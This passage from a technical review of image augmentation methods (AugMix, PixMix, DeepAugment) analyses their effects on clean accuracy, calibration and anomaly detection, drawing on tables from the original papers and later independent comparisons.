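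Changing only the pictures that PixMix mixes in can move clean error and corruption error in the same direction or in opposite directions. On CIFAR-100, mixing in real photographs matches AutoAugment's clean error but gives a higher corruption error than the default set. On ImageNet, using fractals alone lowers clean error from the default set's 22.6% to 22.0% but raises the mCE. Using visualizations from a single ResNet lowers both, with a clean error of 22.1%.

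Newer methods can also improve clean accuracy greatly without adding much robustness. *S²-FracMix* compares six image-mixing methods on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18. Its own method reaches 82.7% accuracy on clean images and 53.8% on corrupted ones, while PixMix reaches 79.7% and 69.5% with a Wide ResNet. The comparison is rough because the networks and training differ, but the network alone is unlikely to explain both PixMix's 16-point lead on corrupted images and its three-point deficit on clean ones. Within the *S²-FracMix* table, CutMix is half a point more accurate than FMix, a related method, on clean images and almost four points less accurate on corrupted ones.

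Most of the gain in clean accuracy therefore seems to come from augmentation in general. Robustness could still contribute a little, since some ordinary test photographs are dark, grainy or out of focus, and a robust network might label more of those correctly. None of the three papers tests this by checking whether the gain is larger on the poorer photographs.

### Differences in training time

On ImageNet, the AugMix network trained for 180 epochs, while the baseline probably trained for the usual 90. The consistency loss also triples the images per step, so the AugMix network processes 180 × 3 = 540 images per training photograph, six times as many as a network trained normally for 90 epochs.

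AugMix leads the baseline by 1.5 points but leads AutoAugment, which was also trained for 180 epochs, by only 0.4, and it still processes three times as many images as AutoAugment. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained AugMix networks for 90 epochs to test the method's sensitivity to its settings, but they reported only those networks' results on corrupted images.

Longer training might not have helped the baseline as much, because a network that sees the same photographs repeatedly can begin to memorize them, while augmentation keeps changing them. MosaicML says in its documentation that AugMix is more useful with longer training, larger models and smaller datasets. A fair test would train both networks for 90 epochs and both for 180, since AugMix may need the longer schedule to help.

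The consistency loss is another possible source of the gain. The AugMix paper's component tests report only corruption error, so they don't show how much the loss contributes to clean accuracy. MosaicML trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with AugMix's images but without the loss and gained about 0.5 points, a third of the published 1.5. The PixMix paper also leaves out the loss and reports a gain of 1.1 points. These experiments used different schedules and lists of operations, but they suggest that the altered images alone add about 0.5 to 1 point.

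DeepAugment has a similar problem, because its two sets of distorted copies triple the number of images in each pass through the training data.

The other clean errors in the PixMix paper strengthen the suspicion that its ImageNet baseline missed the 90 epochs of fine-tuning. Cutout, Mixup, CutMix, AutoAugment, AugMix and PixMix alter images in very different ways, but all six have clean errors between 22.4% and 22.9%, at least one percentage point below the baseline. Extra training shared by all six would explain this. The clean errors for SIN (25.4%), EDSR (23.5%) and speckle noise (24.2%) exactly match those in the earlier DeepAugment paper, so these networks were probably reused without the fine-tuning, and the baseline may have been too.

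Differences in training length are less likely to affect the CIFAR comparisons. In the PixMix paper, every CIFAR network trains for 100 epochs, and in the AugMix paper, each architecture trains for a fixed number of epochs regardless of the method. PixMix improves accuracy by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on CIFAR-100. AugMix improves it by 0.3 points on average over the four CIFAR-10 networks, though its loss still triples the number of images processed in each epoch.

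### Differences small enough to be chance

Several of the differences are only a few tenths of a point. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so 0.1 points is ten images. If a network has a true error rate $p$ and the test contains $n$ images, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Because the test set is finite, an error of 4.4% on CIFAR-10 has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. The standard error is about 0.4 points for the CIFAR-100 baseline and 0.2 for the ImageNet baseline. Comparing two networks on the same test images removes some of this uncertainty, because both tend to fail on the hardest images. But training adds more variation, since the initial weights and the order of the training images are random. The three papers report one clean error for each setting, without a spread over repeated runs.

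PixMix's 0.2-point improvement on CIFAR-10 could therefore easily be chance, as could AugMix's 0.1-point improvement with ResNeXt. The 0.4-point increase with the All Convolutional Network is not conclusive either. On ImageNet, a gain of 1.3 or 1.5 points means the network classifies about 650 or 750 more images correctly, which is too many to be explained by sampling error. The training schedule is the greater concern for those results.

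PixMix's improvement in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 held across several settings. Hendrycks and colleagues varied the number of mixing rounds and the strength of the blending, and all nine combinations had a clean error between 19.7% and 20.3%, at least one percentage point below the baseline's 21.3%. A single lucky PixMix run therefore can't explain the improvement, although an unlucky baseline run could explain part of it.

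Implementation details can matter more than these differences. SIN's clean error on ImageNet is 27.2% in one paper and 25.4% in another, a gap of 1.8 points, which is larger than any gain in clean accuracy from AugMix or PixMix on ImageNet. In the AugMix paper, SIN was trained from scratch with weaker stylization than in the original method.

### Why augmentation can raise or lower clean accuracy

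Augmentation can improve clean accuracy through regularization, which makes a network less likely to fit details peculiar to its training images. A network that sees the same photograph of a bakery many times can memorize it. If the photograph's colours and position change each time, the network is more likely to learn features that bakeries share.

Regularization should help most when the network is large and there are few training images. The results on DeepFashion Remixed, a clothing dataset with only 48,000 training images, fit this. Every augmentation that Hendrycks and colleagues tried raised the score on ordinary test images. Even speckle noise raised it, from 77.6 to 78.9, though it slightly increases clean error on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images.

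The benefits of different kinds of regularization overlap. On CIFAR-100, PixMix and CutMix each lower clean error by 1.0 points alone, but by only 1.4 points together. A new method is therefore likely to improve a baseline less if that baseline already includes strong regularization. The Wide ResNet in the PixMix paper already used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

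Augmentation can also lower clean accuracy if the network has too little capacity, because the weights it uses to handle distorted images are not available for distinguishing similar classes in clear ones. DeepAugment and AugMix together raise clean error by 0.3 points on ResNet-50 but lower it by 0.6 on ResNeXt-101, which has more than three times as many parameters. In the AugMix paper, the All Convolutional Network is the least accurate of the four networks under ordinary training and the only one whose clean accuracy falls with AugMix. Its clean accuracy also falls with Mixup, CutMix and AutoAugment.

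Capacity does not fully explain how much a network's clean accuracy gains from AugMix. ResNeXt, the most accurate of the CIFAR-10 networks, gains only 0.1 points, compared with 0.9 for DenseNet. ResNeXt may have less room to improve.

Augmentation does harm most directly when it removes the information that determines the label. This may have happened with the storefront images, where style transfer raises clean error from 27.2% to 29.9% and DeepAugment raises it to 30.5%, while AugMix lowers it to 26.6%. People often identify a business by the lettering, logo and colours of its sign. Style transfer and DeepAugment change surfaces and colours throughout the image, and could make a pharmacy's sign unreadable while leaving the building recognizable. The network then has to learn "pharmacy" from an image without good evidence for it. Hendrycks and colleagues do not test this explanation, but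 it would account for DeepAugment's different results on ImageNet, where a dog is still recognizable in strange colours.

AugMix's classification loss also offers some protection, because in the usual implementation it uses only the unaltered photograph. Unlike PixMix, AugMix never requires the network to match a badly distorted image directly to a label, though such an image can still harm training through the consistency loss.

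### Independent comparisons

Yoo and Yoon tested the methods on four datasets as part of their work on flat minima. The table shows clean error, calculated from their accuracies. RandAugment applies random operations from AutoAugment's list at a single chosen strength, and StyleAug randomizes an image's style. The tinyImageNet dataset is a version of ImageNet with smaller images and fewer classes.

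| Training method | ImageNet | tinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.5% | 35.3% | 9.8% | 35.2% |
| AugMix | 30.7% | 34.9% | 4.4% | 29.6% |
| RandAugment | 31.2% | 29.9% | 4.2% | 25.8% |
| PixMix | 33.1% | 33.0% | 4.3% | 25.3% |
| DeepAugment | 35.0% | 30.5% | 19.1% | 50.8% |
| StyleAug | 45.7% | 49.4% | 9.4% | 61.2% |

AugMix and PixMix lower clean error on the three smaller datasets, as expected from regularization, but every method raises it on ImageNet. AugMix raises it by only 0.15 points and PixMix by 2.6, although the original PixMix paper reports a 1.3-point decrease. DeepAugment lowers clean error only on tinyImageNet and raises it sharply on both CIFAR datasets.

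The very large gains on CIFAR-10 are mostly due to the baseline's high error. PixMix ends at 4.3% error and AugMix at 4.4%, almost exactly where they end in the PixMix paper. But ordinary training has an error of 9.8% here and 4.4% in that paper, so the gain is more than five points here and less than one point there.

The ImageNet baseline is also weaker. Its error is 30.5%, compared with 23.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50, so the comparison probably used a smaller network or shorter training. Either could explain why strong augmentation hurts accuracy here, since a small network has less spare capacity and a short schedule leaves less time to learn from difficult images. The original PixMix network, by contrast, started from pretrained weights and trained for 90 more epochs. Both results may therefore be correct, but PixMix's improvement on ImageNet evidently depends on the training conditions.

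RandAugment, a general-purpose method, does about as well as PixMix on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and better on the other two datasets. Yoo and Yoon also report only a weak correlation between clean accuracy and robustness, with every combination of gains and losses in the two. For example, PixMix improved robustness but reduced accuracy on ImageNet, StyleAug did the reverse on CIFAR-10, and StyleAug reduced both on CIFAR-100.

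### Successors and newer models

The later methods mostly aim to improve corruption robustness while preserving clean accuracy. *PRIME* (2021) builds its training images from a broader family of random transformations meant to preserve an image's meaning. It attributes its success to mixing and to the diversity of these basic transformations, which AugMix lacks. It also criticizes DeepAugment as difficult to understand and apply during training, and recommends its own recipe for fields with little data, such as medical imaging. Those are the fields where regularization would be most likely to improve clean accuracy as well.

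The noise in NoisyMix could reduce clean accuracy. According to *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, adding noise only to patches of an image prevents this loss. Patch Uniform also adds noise to patches, but in the AugMix paper, a ResNet-50 trained with it had a clean error of 24.5% on ImageNet, 0.6 points above the baseline, even after a search over 30 settings.

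Combining AugMix with adversarial training, as RobustAugMix does, may avoid the drop in clean accuracy that adversarial training usually causes. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* reports that RobustAugMix improved clean accuracy in earlier work on medical images. Its classification loss still uses the clean image, which could explain the difference from ordinary adversarial training.

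The effect of a single augmentation has also become harder to isolate. *Suppress and Diversify* describes later work that combines several augmentations through ensembles of networks or builds them into full training recipes with other kinds of regularization. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) notes that fine-tuning a model pretrained on a large dataset can itself make it substantially more robust than training from scratch. Such a model has already been trained on far more varied images than ImageNet contains, so AugMix or PixMix may add less.

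There is little direct evidence on this. In a bachelor's thesis, *A Comparative Evaluation of Accuracy-Robustness Trade-offs in Modern Image Data Augmentation Methods*, Gong (2026) applied AugMix and seven other augmentations to ViT-B, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. The baseline reached 97.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after only 30 epochs, which suggests it started from pretrained weights.

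AugMix lowered ViT-B's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 97.8% to 96.9%, the lowest of the eight augmentations, but raised it on CIFAR-100 from 87.3% to 87.9%. CutMix gave the highest accuracy on both, at 98.3% and 88.5%. With a ResNet-18, AugMix changed accuracy in the same directions, from 84.6% to 84.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.8% to 60.0% on CIFAR-100. The ResNet-18 results are less informative because the network was poorly trained by the standards of the AugMix paper, where ordinary networks reach about 94% to 96% on CIFAR-10.

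The thesis also includes images of stained tissue from bowel cancer research. On these images, AugMix reduced ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 84.5% to 78.0% but increased ViT-B's from 92.1% to 93.6%. Some harm would be expected, because several of AugMix's operations change colours, which carry information in stained tissue. The larger network still improved, which is consistent with the role of capacity, but one student project isn't enough to confirm it. The thesis does not cover DeepAugment or PixMix, and there seems to be no published comparison of all three methods on a large pretrained model.

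## Effects on calibration

AugMix and PixMix usually lower calibration error by a few points on clean images and by much more on corrupted ones. The two are reported separately because an ordinary network's confidence falls more slowly than its accuracy as images get worse, so a network that is nearly calibrated on clean images can be badly overconfident on blurred ones. Unless another measure is named, the figures below are RMS calibration errors, the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy.

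### Calibration error on clean and altered images

In the AugMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues measured calibration on CIFAR-10 for four network designs. The table gives the averages.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.7% | 23.0% |
| Cutout | 4.7% | 22.5% |
| CutMix | 4.2% | 19.6% |
| AutoAugment, overlapping operations removed | 4.6% | 17.4% |
| Mixup | 13.9% | 11.4% |
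| Adversarial training | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| AugMix | 3.6% | 8.5% |

How much AugMix improves calibration on clean images depends on the network. It lowers the calibration error of the All Convolutional Network from 5.4% to 2.2%, even though it slightly reduces its clean accuracy, while ResNeXt stays at 3.0%. On corrupted images, calibration error falls for all four networks, including from 27.6% to 8.7% for the Wide ResNet and from 16.4% to 8.3% for ResNeXt.

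The PixMix paper covers more methods and more kinds of shift. These are its results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. "No loss" again means AugMix without its consistency loss. ANT trains the model on adversarially chosen noise.

| Training method | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.6% | 12.0% | 20.7% | 19.7% |
| Cutout | 3.8% | 11.1% | 17.1% | 14.6% |
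| Mixup | 5.8% | 7.3% | 13.2% | 44.6% |
| CutMix | 6.2% | 9.1% | 15.3% | 43.5% |
| AutoAugment | 3.6% | 8.0% | 14.3% | 12.6% |
| AugMix, no loss | 4.5% | 9.2% | 15.0% | 13.2% |
| SIN | 4.2% | 6.5% | 14.0% | 16.2% |
| EDSR | 4.5% | 8.4% | 15.7% | 16.7% |
| Noise2Net | 4.4% | 8.9% | 16.3% | 15.2% |
| ANT | 7.0% | 10.3% | 19.3% | 22.9% |
| Adversarial training (L∞) | 15.5% | 10.2% | 15.1% | 10.2% |
| PixMix | 3.6% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 11.0% |

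PixMix has the lowest calibration error on both sets of corruptions and ties with AutoAugment for the lowest on clean images. Adversarial training gives slightly better calibration on renditions, but the adversarially trained network mislabels 45.5% of clean photographs. PixMix's largest lead is on ImageNet-C-bar, where its resemblance to some of the corruptions probably helps. EDSR and Noise2Net also improve calibration on every test set, though by less than PixMix. The comparison does not include the full DeepAugment method.

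The gains are larger on the CIFAR datasets. With PixMix, calibration error falls from 6.4% to 2.6% on clean CIFAR-10 and from 22.7% to 3.7% on CIFAR-10-C. On CIFAR-100 it falls from 14.6% to 7.0% for clean images and from 31.2% to 8.1% for corrupted ones.

Small differences between the clean figures mean little, because the measured calibration error isn't zero even for a perfectly calibrated network. In the AugMix paper, each bin holds 100 predictions. If the true accuracy in a bin is 80%, the observed accuracy will typically differ from it by $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 100}$, or 4 points, by chance. With bins of this size, a perfectly calibrated network with PixMix's clean ImageNet error of 22.6% would have a measured RMS calibration error of up to about 4.2%. If the PixMix paper used the same bin size, the 3.6% reported for both PixMix and AutoAugment may be mostly noise, and it doesn't show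 which is better calibrated. For ResNeXt on CIFAR-10, the same limit is about 2%, which leaves AugMix little room to improve on the baseline of 3.0%.

The ImageNet baseline may also have missed the 90 epochs of fine-tuning that the augmented networks received. This matters less for calibration than for accuracy, because extra epochs without augmentation could have made the baseline more overconfident. Guo and colleagues found that late in training a network can become more accurate while its probabilities get worse. In their CIFAR-100 example, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test loss rose.

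### How augmentation lowers overconfidence

A network becomes overconfident when it can label nearly all its training images correctly. Guo and colleagues explain that it can then reduce its training loss further only by raising its confidence. The loss on a correct prediction is 0.105 at 90% confidence and 0.010 at 99%, so training keeps raising confidence. The network still makes mistakes on new images, with the same high confidence.

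Harder training images change this calculation. Suppose there are two classes, and the network mislabels 10% of the augmented training images without being able to tell which ones. If it always reports a confidence of $c$, its average loss is

$$-0.9\ln c - 0.1\ln(1-c)$$

If a two-class model classifies 90% of its training images correctly, its average cross-entropy loss is 0.47 at a confidence of 99% and reaches its minimum of 0.33 at a confidence of 90%. As long as some training images remain too hard to classify correctly, the classification loss is lowest when confidence matches accuracy.

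AugMix's consistency loss pulls together the network's predictions for the clean and altered versions of an image. This restrains confidence on the clean version but raises it on the most heavily altered one. The higher confidence helps calibration only if the network also becomes more accurate on altered images.

The available ablations suggest that the altered images are the main cause of the calibration gains. PixMix uses the ordinary classification loss and still has the lowest calibration error on corrupted images. In the PixMix paper, AugMix without its consistency loss lowered a Wide ResNet's calibration error on CIFAR-10-C from 22.7% to 9.4%, a 59% reduction. With the loss, the reduction in the original AugMix paper was 68% for a narrower Wide ResNet. On clean images, the reductions were 20% without the loss and 38% with it, so the loss may matter more there. The two papers used different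 networks and baselines, and the AugMix paper's component tests measured only classification error, so nobody has properly isolated the loss's effect on calibration.

In PixMix, mixing a photograph only with altered copies of itself halves the calibration error on CIFAR-100-C, and adding fractals and feature visualizations nearly halves it again. The kind of picture matters in ways that the explanation based on harder images does not predict. Computing new visualizations from the network during training gave a calibration error of 12.7% instead of 8.1%, although classification error rose by less than a percentage point. Neither paper tests the harder-images explanation directly by reporting how confident or accurate the networks were on their training images.

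Other kinds of regularization have a similar effect. Guo and colleagues varied weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and found that calibration kept improving as they increased the penalty well beyond the value that gave the best accuracy.

### Mixup's blended labels

Mixup also lowers confidence, but by far too much on clean CIFAR-10, probably because it blends labels. An image that is 60% dog and 40% cat is labeled in the same proportions, so the loss is lowest when the network's confidence in "dog" is 60%. If the mixing proportion is uniform between 0 and 1, the larger share of the label averages only 75%.

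The network's confidence is also low on unmixed photographs. It labels about 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so an average confidence near 81%, for example, would give the calibration error of 13.9% in the table. In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) compared confidence with accuracy in 15 bins on CIFAR-100 and also found underconfidence, but only in the networks trained with Mixup.

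Mixup halves the calibration error on CIFAR-10-C but more than doubles it on clean images, because it lowers confidence, which suits corrupted images, where accuracy is lower. On clean CIFAR-100, a harder dataset where the baseline is much more overconfident, Mixup lowers calibration error from 14.6% to 10.5%. Wen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which Mixup improved the calibration of single networks, so its effect depends on how overconfident the network was to begin with.

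On renditions, Mixup's calibration error is 44.6% and CutMix's is 43.5%, more than twice the baseline's. Cutout, which alters a patch of the image as CutMix does but does not blend labels, has an error of 14.6%, so blended labels are probably the cause. It is unclear how they produce such a large error, because both methods improve calibration on ImageNet-C and the measure does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. One guess is that the error is related to scoring a 1,000-class network on a test with only 200 classes, since blended labels train a network to spread probability over more classes.

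Blended labels can do less harm when used with PixMix. On CIFAR-100, adding CutMix to PixMix lowered calibration error from 7.0% to 4.4% on clean images and from 8.1% to 6.0% on corrupted ones.

ANT improves robustness but worsens calibration, even though it doesn't change the labels. It lowers the ImageNet-C mCE from 78.2% to 67.0%, a larger reduction than AugMix achieves without its consistency loss, and leaves clean error unchanged. But it raises calibration error from 5.6% to 7.0% on clean images and from 19.7% to 22.9% on renditions. Adversarial training nearly triples clean calibration error on ImageNet, to 15.5%.

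### How much of the gain is higher accuracy

Calibration can improve simply because the network makes fewer mistakes. If an overconfident network keeps the same average confidence, each extra point of accuracy narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy by roughly one point. The next table compares the drops in classification error and calibration error, both in percentage points.

| Method and test set | Fall in classification error | Fall in calibration error |
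|---|---|---|
| AugMix, CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| PixMix, CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 7.6 |
| PixMix, ImageNet | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| AugMix, CIFAR-10-C | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| PixMix, CIFAR-10-C | 16.9 | 19.0 |
| PixMix, CIFAR-100-C | 19.5 | 23.1 |
| PixMix, ImageNet-C-bar | 16.7 | 14.9 |
| PixMix, ImageNet-R | 3.7 | 8.7 |

On corrupted images, accuracy rises enough to account for most or all of the improvement in calibration. On the clean CIFAR sets and on renditions, the gain in accuracy is much too small to explain the improvement, so confidence must have changed. On clean ImageNet, higher accuracy could explain up to 1.3 points of the 2.0-point improvement.

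These are upper limits on what accuracy contributes, because a network that recognizes more corrupted images will usually also be more confident about them, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks by less. Networks with similar accuracy can also differ widely in calibration. On CIFAR-100-C, Mixup and AutoAugment have nearly the same classification error, but calibration errors of 13.0% and 24.9%. Calibration also differs between two variants of PixMix, neither of which changes the labels. Mixing only with pictures from the set gives about the same classification error as using visualizations computed during training, but less than half the calibration error.

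*Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration* (2026) changes the network rather than the training images. Its transformer is substantially more accurate on CIFAR-10-C than one earlier design and has a better Brier score, but its calibration error is about the same.

### What temperature scaling would achieve

Temperature scaling is a much cheaper way to reduce overconfidence. With a temperature of $T$, as *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) sets out, the new confidence for an image with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ is

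$$\max_i \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 lowers confidence. The researcher chooses the $T$ that minimizes the average negative log probability of the correct class on held-out images.

Suppose a two-class network gives its chosen class a logit 3 higher than the other on every held-out photograph. Its confidence is always $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or 95%, but only 85% of its predictions are correct. Dividing the logits by the best temperature $T$ lowers the confidence to 85%, so $3/T = \ln(0.85/0.15)$ and $T \approx 1.73$.

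When the images become foggy, accuracy falls to 60%, but the difference between the logits only shrinks to 2.5. Without temperature scaling, confidence would be 92%, 32 points too high. With $T = 1.73$ it is 81%, still 21 points too high. Only a temperature of about 6.2 would calibrate the network on these images, and finding that value would require labelled foggy images.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) measured this effect with a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using 16 corruptions at five severities. It compared ways of estimating confidence, none of which was an augmentation method. The ensemble averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks. Test-time dropout averages repeated predictions from one network, with random parts switched off each time. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE),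 which averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, for the median corrupted test set and for the 75th percentile, where calibration is worse.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Test-time dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
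| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Every method became less reliable as the shift grew, and good calibration on clean images did not usually carry over to shifted ones. Temperature scaling worked well for mild corruptions but less well than ensembles for severe ones. On a dataset of advertising clicks, it raised the median expected calibration error (ECE) from 9.7% to 11.3%. The ensembles' advantage doesn't seem to come from having more parameters, because doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its calibration under medium or strong shifts. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

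The AugMix and PixMix papers report no results with temperature scaling, so how much of their calibration gain would remain after it can only be estimated. On clean images, the remaining gain would probably be small. Wen and colleagues cite ECEs of 0.54% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on CIFAR-100 for a temperature-scaled Wide ResNet, which leaves an augmentation very little to improve.

On corrupted images, more of the augmentations' calibration benefit should remain after temperature scaling. In Ovadia and colleagues' experiments, temperature scaling cut the median ECE by 61% on CIFAR-10 and 29% on ImageNet, but it cut the 75th-percentile ECE by only 38% and 21%. AugMix cuts the RMS calibration error on CIFAR-10-C by 63%. PixMix cuts it by 84% there and by 48% on ImageNet-C. The comparison is rough because the networks and measures differ, but a single temperature could plausibly achieve a good part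 of AugMix's improvement on CIFAR-10-C and is less likely to match PixMix's. Augmentation also makes the network more accurate on corrupted images, which temperature scaling cannot do.

### Ensembles and augmentation together

Ensembles and augmentation both improve calibration, but combining them can undo some of the benefit. Suppose four networks assign probabilities of 90%, 90%, 90% and 30% to the correct class. The ensemble's average is 75%, and its answer is right even though one member's was probably wrong. Averaging therefore tends to raise accuracy and lower confidence. Ordinary networks are overconfident, so both changes help. Networks trained with Mixup are already underconfident on clean images, and averaging makes the underconfidence worse.

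Wen and colleagues found this pattern with three ensemble methods. The table gives ECE for ensembles of four separately trained Wide ResNets. Their remedy, CAMixup, applies Mixup only to classes on which the network is currently overconfident.

| Training of each network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8% | 9.8% | 2.1% | 13.8% |
| Mixup | 6.2% | 8.0% | 9.4% | 8.9% |
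| CAMixup | 1.9% | 4.4% | 5.2% | 8.6% |
| AugMix | 0.6% | 3.3% | 5.1% | 6.7% |
| AugMix and Mixup | 2.7% | 4.3% | 6.9% | 7.6% |

Mixup makes the ensemble more accurate on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but raises its clean ECE about eightfold on CIFAR-10 and more than fourfold on CIFAR-100. Label smoothing, which moves a fixed share of each label to the other classes, harms calibration similarly. Wen and colleagues conclude that softened labels cause the harm, and that AugMix, which does not change labels, can be used with an ensemble "without any calibration issue".

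Their figures only partly support this. AugMix gives the lowest calibration error on both sets of corrupted images and on clean CIFAR-10. On clean CIFAR-100, however, it raises the ensemble's ECE from 2.1% to 5.1%, nearly as much as CAMixup does. In an ensemble whose members share most of their weights, the ECE on CIFAR-100 hardly changes, at 2.8% without AugMix and 3.0% with it. Keeping labels whole evidently does not guarantee that an ensemble will be well calibrated. AugMix's consistency loss also holds down confidence on clean images, which could have the same effect as a softened label when averaging lowers confidence again, though Wen and colleagues did not test this.

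Temperature scaling corrects the underconfidence on clean images but not the remaining errors under corruption. When Wen and colleagues added it to CAMixup ensembles, calibration improved on the clean test set but not on the corrupted one. *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) instead gives each ensemble member a different augmentation. It also mixes some unaltered images into the training data to avoid miscalibration on clean images, and reports better calibration and accuracy on both clean and shifted data.

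### Real-world shifts and newer models

AugMix's advantage may not extend beyond artificial corruptions. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that aggressive augmentation methods such as AugMix do well on corrupted CIFAR images but poorly on WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that arise in practice, such as tissue images from different hospitals. The paper's own method, which encourages a network to rely on features that are stable across shifts, has an ECE of 2.4% on the tissue images and often improves further with temperature scaling. The comparison is not neutral, since the paper proposes a rival method, but the pattern fits the evidence that AugMix benefits from resembling the test corruptions.

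*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) describes calibration under shift as largely under-studied. It tests every combination of five training methods and ten corrections applied after training, and compares calibrating networks before and after they are combined into an ensemble. A similar experiment that included AugMix and PixMix among the training methods would show how much of their calibration benefit a later correction could replace.

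Some calibration work on vision-language models, which match images to text, now focuses on the adaptation step. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies prompt tuning, which adapts a pretrained model by training the text input that describes each class. It tests calibration on several natural shifts, including ImageNet-R. On classes outside the tuning data in a set of specialized benchmarks, a model without any tuning averaged 74.3% accuracy and 4.4% ECE. The proposed method improves calibration without AugMix or PixMix, so its results don't show whether those augmentations would still help such a model.

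## Effects on anomaly detection

In its own paper's tests, PixMix improves a classifier's anomaly detection on every dataset. AugMix improves it on some datasets, and one half of DeepAugment makes it clearly worse. The size of these effects depends heavily on which anomalies are used in the tests.

### Why robustness might harm detection

The simplest detector flags an image as anomalous when the classifier's confidence is low. Ordinary training never teaches the network to be less confident about unfamiliar images, since every training image belongs to one of the known classes. The detector works only because unfamiliar images tend to give weaker evidence for any particular class.

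Training for robustness could remove the difference in confidence between normal images and anomalies. Suppose a classifier trained on dogs but not foxes has 80% confidence on a photo of a dog and 60% on a photo of a fox, partly because no dog in the training set was quite the fox's colour. If augmentation then teaches the network to ignore colour, its confidence on the fox may rise to 85%. The fox would then look more normal than the dog, which lowers the AUROC, the chance that an anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a normal image.

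PixMix trains the network to confidently label photographs covered in fractals, so Hendrycks and colleagues thought the network might also learn to treat other strange images as normal. They report in the PixMix paper that they were surprised to find that anomalies became easier to detect.

One possible reason is that PixMix adds the same fractals to photographs of every class, so a fractal gives no information about the label. A network given only the fractal would minimize its loss by assigning every class equal probability, and the detector needs such low confidence. AugMix has no equivalent because everything it mixes in comes from the photograph itself. However, this can only be part of the explanation, because on CIFAR-100, mixing photographs only with altered copies of themselves produces 8.8 of the 11.6 points that PixMix gains.

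### AUROC in the PixMix experiments

The PixMix paper reports the average AUROC (higher is better) over seven sets of anomalies. Three are synthetic: Gaussian noise, Rademacher noise (in which every pixel takes one of two values) and blobs. The other four contain photographs of textures, house numbers (SVHN) and scenes (LSUN and Places69). "No loss" again means AugMix without its consistency loss.

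| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 91.9% | 77.7% | 79.7% |
| Cutout | 91.4% | 74.3% | 81.7% |
| Mixup | 88.2% | 71.7% | 72.2% |
| CutMix | 92.0% | 74.4% | 78.4% |
| AutoAugment | 93.2% | 80.4% | 84.4% |
| AugMix, no loss | 89.2% | 84.9% | 84.2% |
| Outlier Exposure | 98.4% | 90.3% | not tested |
| SIN | not tested | not tested | 84.8% |
| EDSR | not tested | not tested | 71.7% |
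| Noise2Net | not tested | not tested | 84.8% |
| ANT | not tested | not tested | 80.9% |
| Adversarial training (L∞) | not tested | not tested | 69.8% |
| Adversarial training (L2) | not tested | not tested | 78.9% |
| PixMix | 97.0% | 89.3% | 85.7% |

AugMix lowers the AUROC by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 but raises it by 7.2 on CIFAR-100 and 4.5 on ImageNet. PixMix raises it by between 5.1 and 11.6 points and performs nearly as well as Outlier Exposure, which trains on a large collection of outlier images. EDSR, one of the two networks that DeepAugment uses to distort images, lowers the AUROC by 8.0 points, while Noise2Net, the variant with random weights, raises it by 5.1. The paper does not test the full DeepAugment method.

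EDSR's result fits the idea that stable predictions harm detection. Of the ImageNet networks in the paper, EDSR and the two adversarially trained networks change their predictions least on gradually altered images, and all three detect anomalies worse than the baseline. The adversarially trained networks mislabel 37% and 46% of clean photographs, which could explain their poor detection. High clean error can't explain EDSR's result, because its clean error is slightly below the baseline's.

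But methods with stable predictions do not always detect anomalies poorly. ANT, which trains on adversarially chosen noise, has the next most stable predictions on ImageNet and a slightly higher AUROC than the baseline. On CIFAR-100, PixMix and AugMix give the most stable predictions of all the methods tested, and only Outlier Exposure has a higher AUROC.

Because the AUROC does not depend on how rare anomalies are, Hendrycks and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which depends on the share of flagged images that are anomalies. The two measures sometimes move in opposite directions. On CIFAR-10, AutoAugment raises the AUROC but lowers the AUPR from 70.9% to 64.6%. On ImageNet, Mixup lowers the AUROC by 7.5 points but raises the AUPR from 48.6% to 51.3%. For AugMix, PixMix, EDSR and Noise2Net, both measures change in the same direction on every dataset.

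### How the choice of anomalies drives the average

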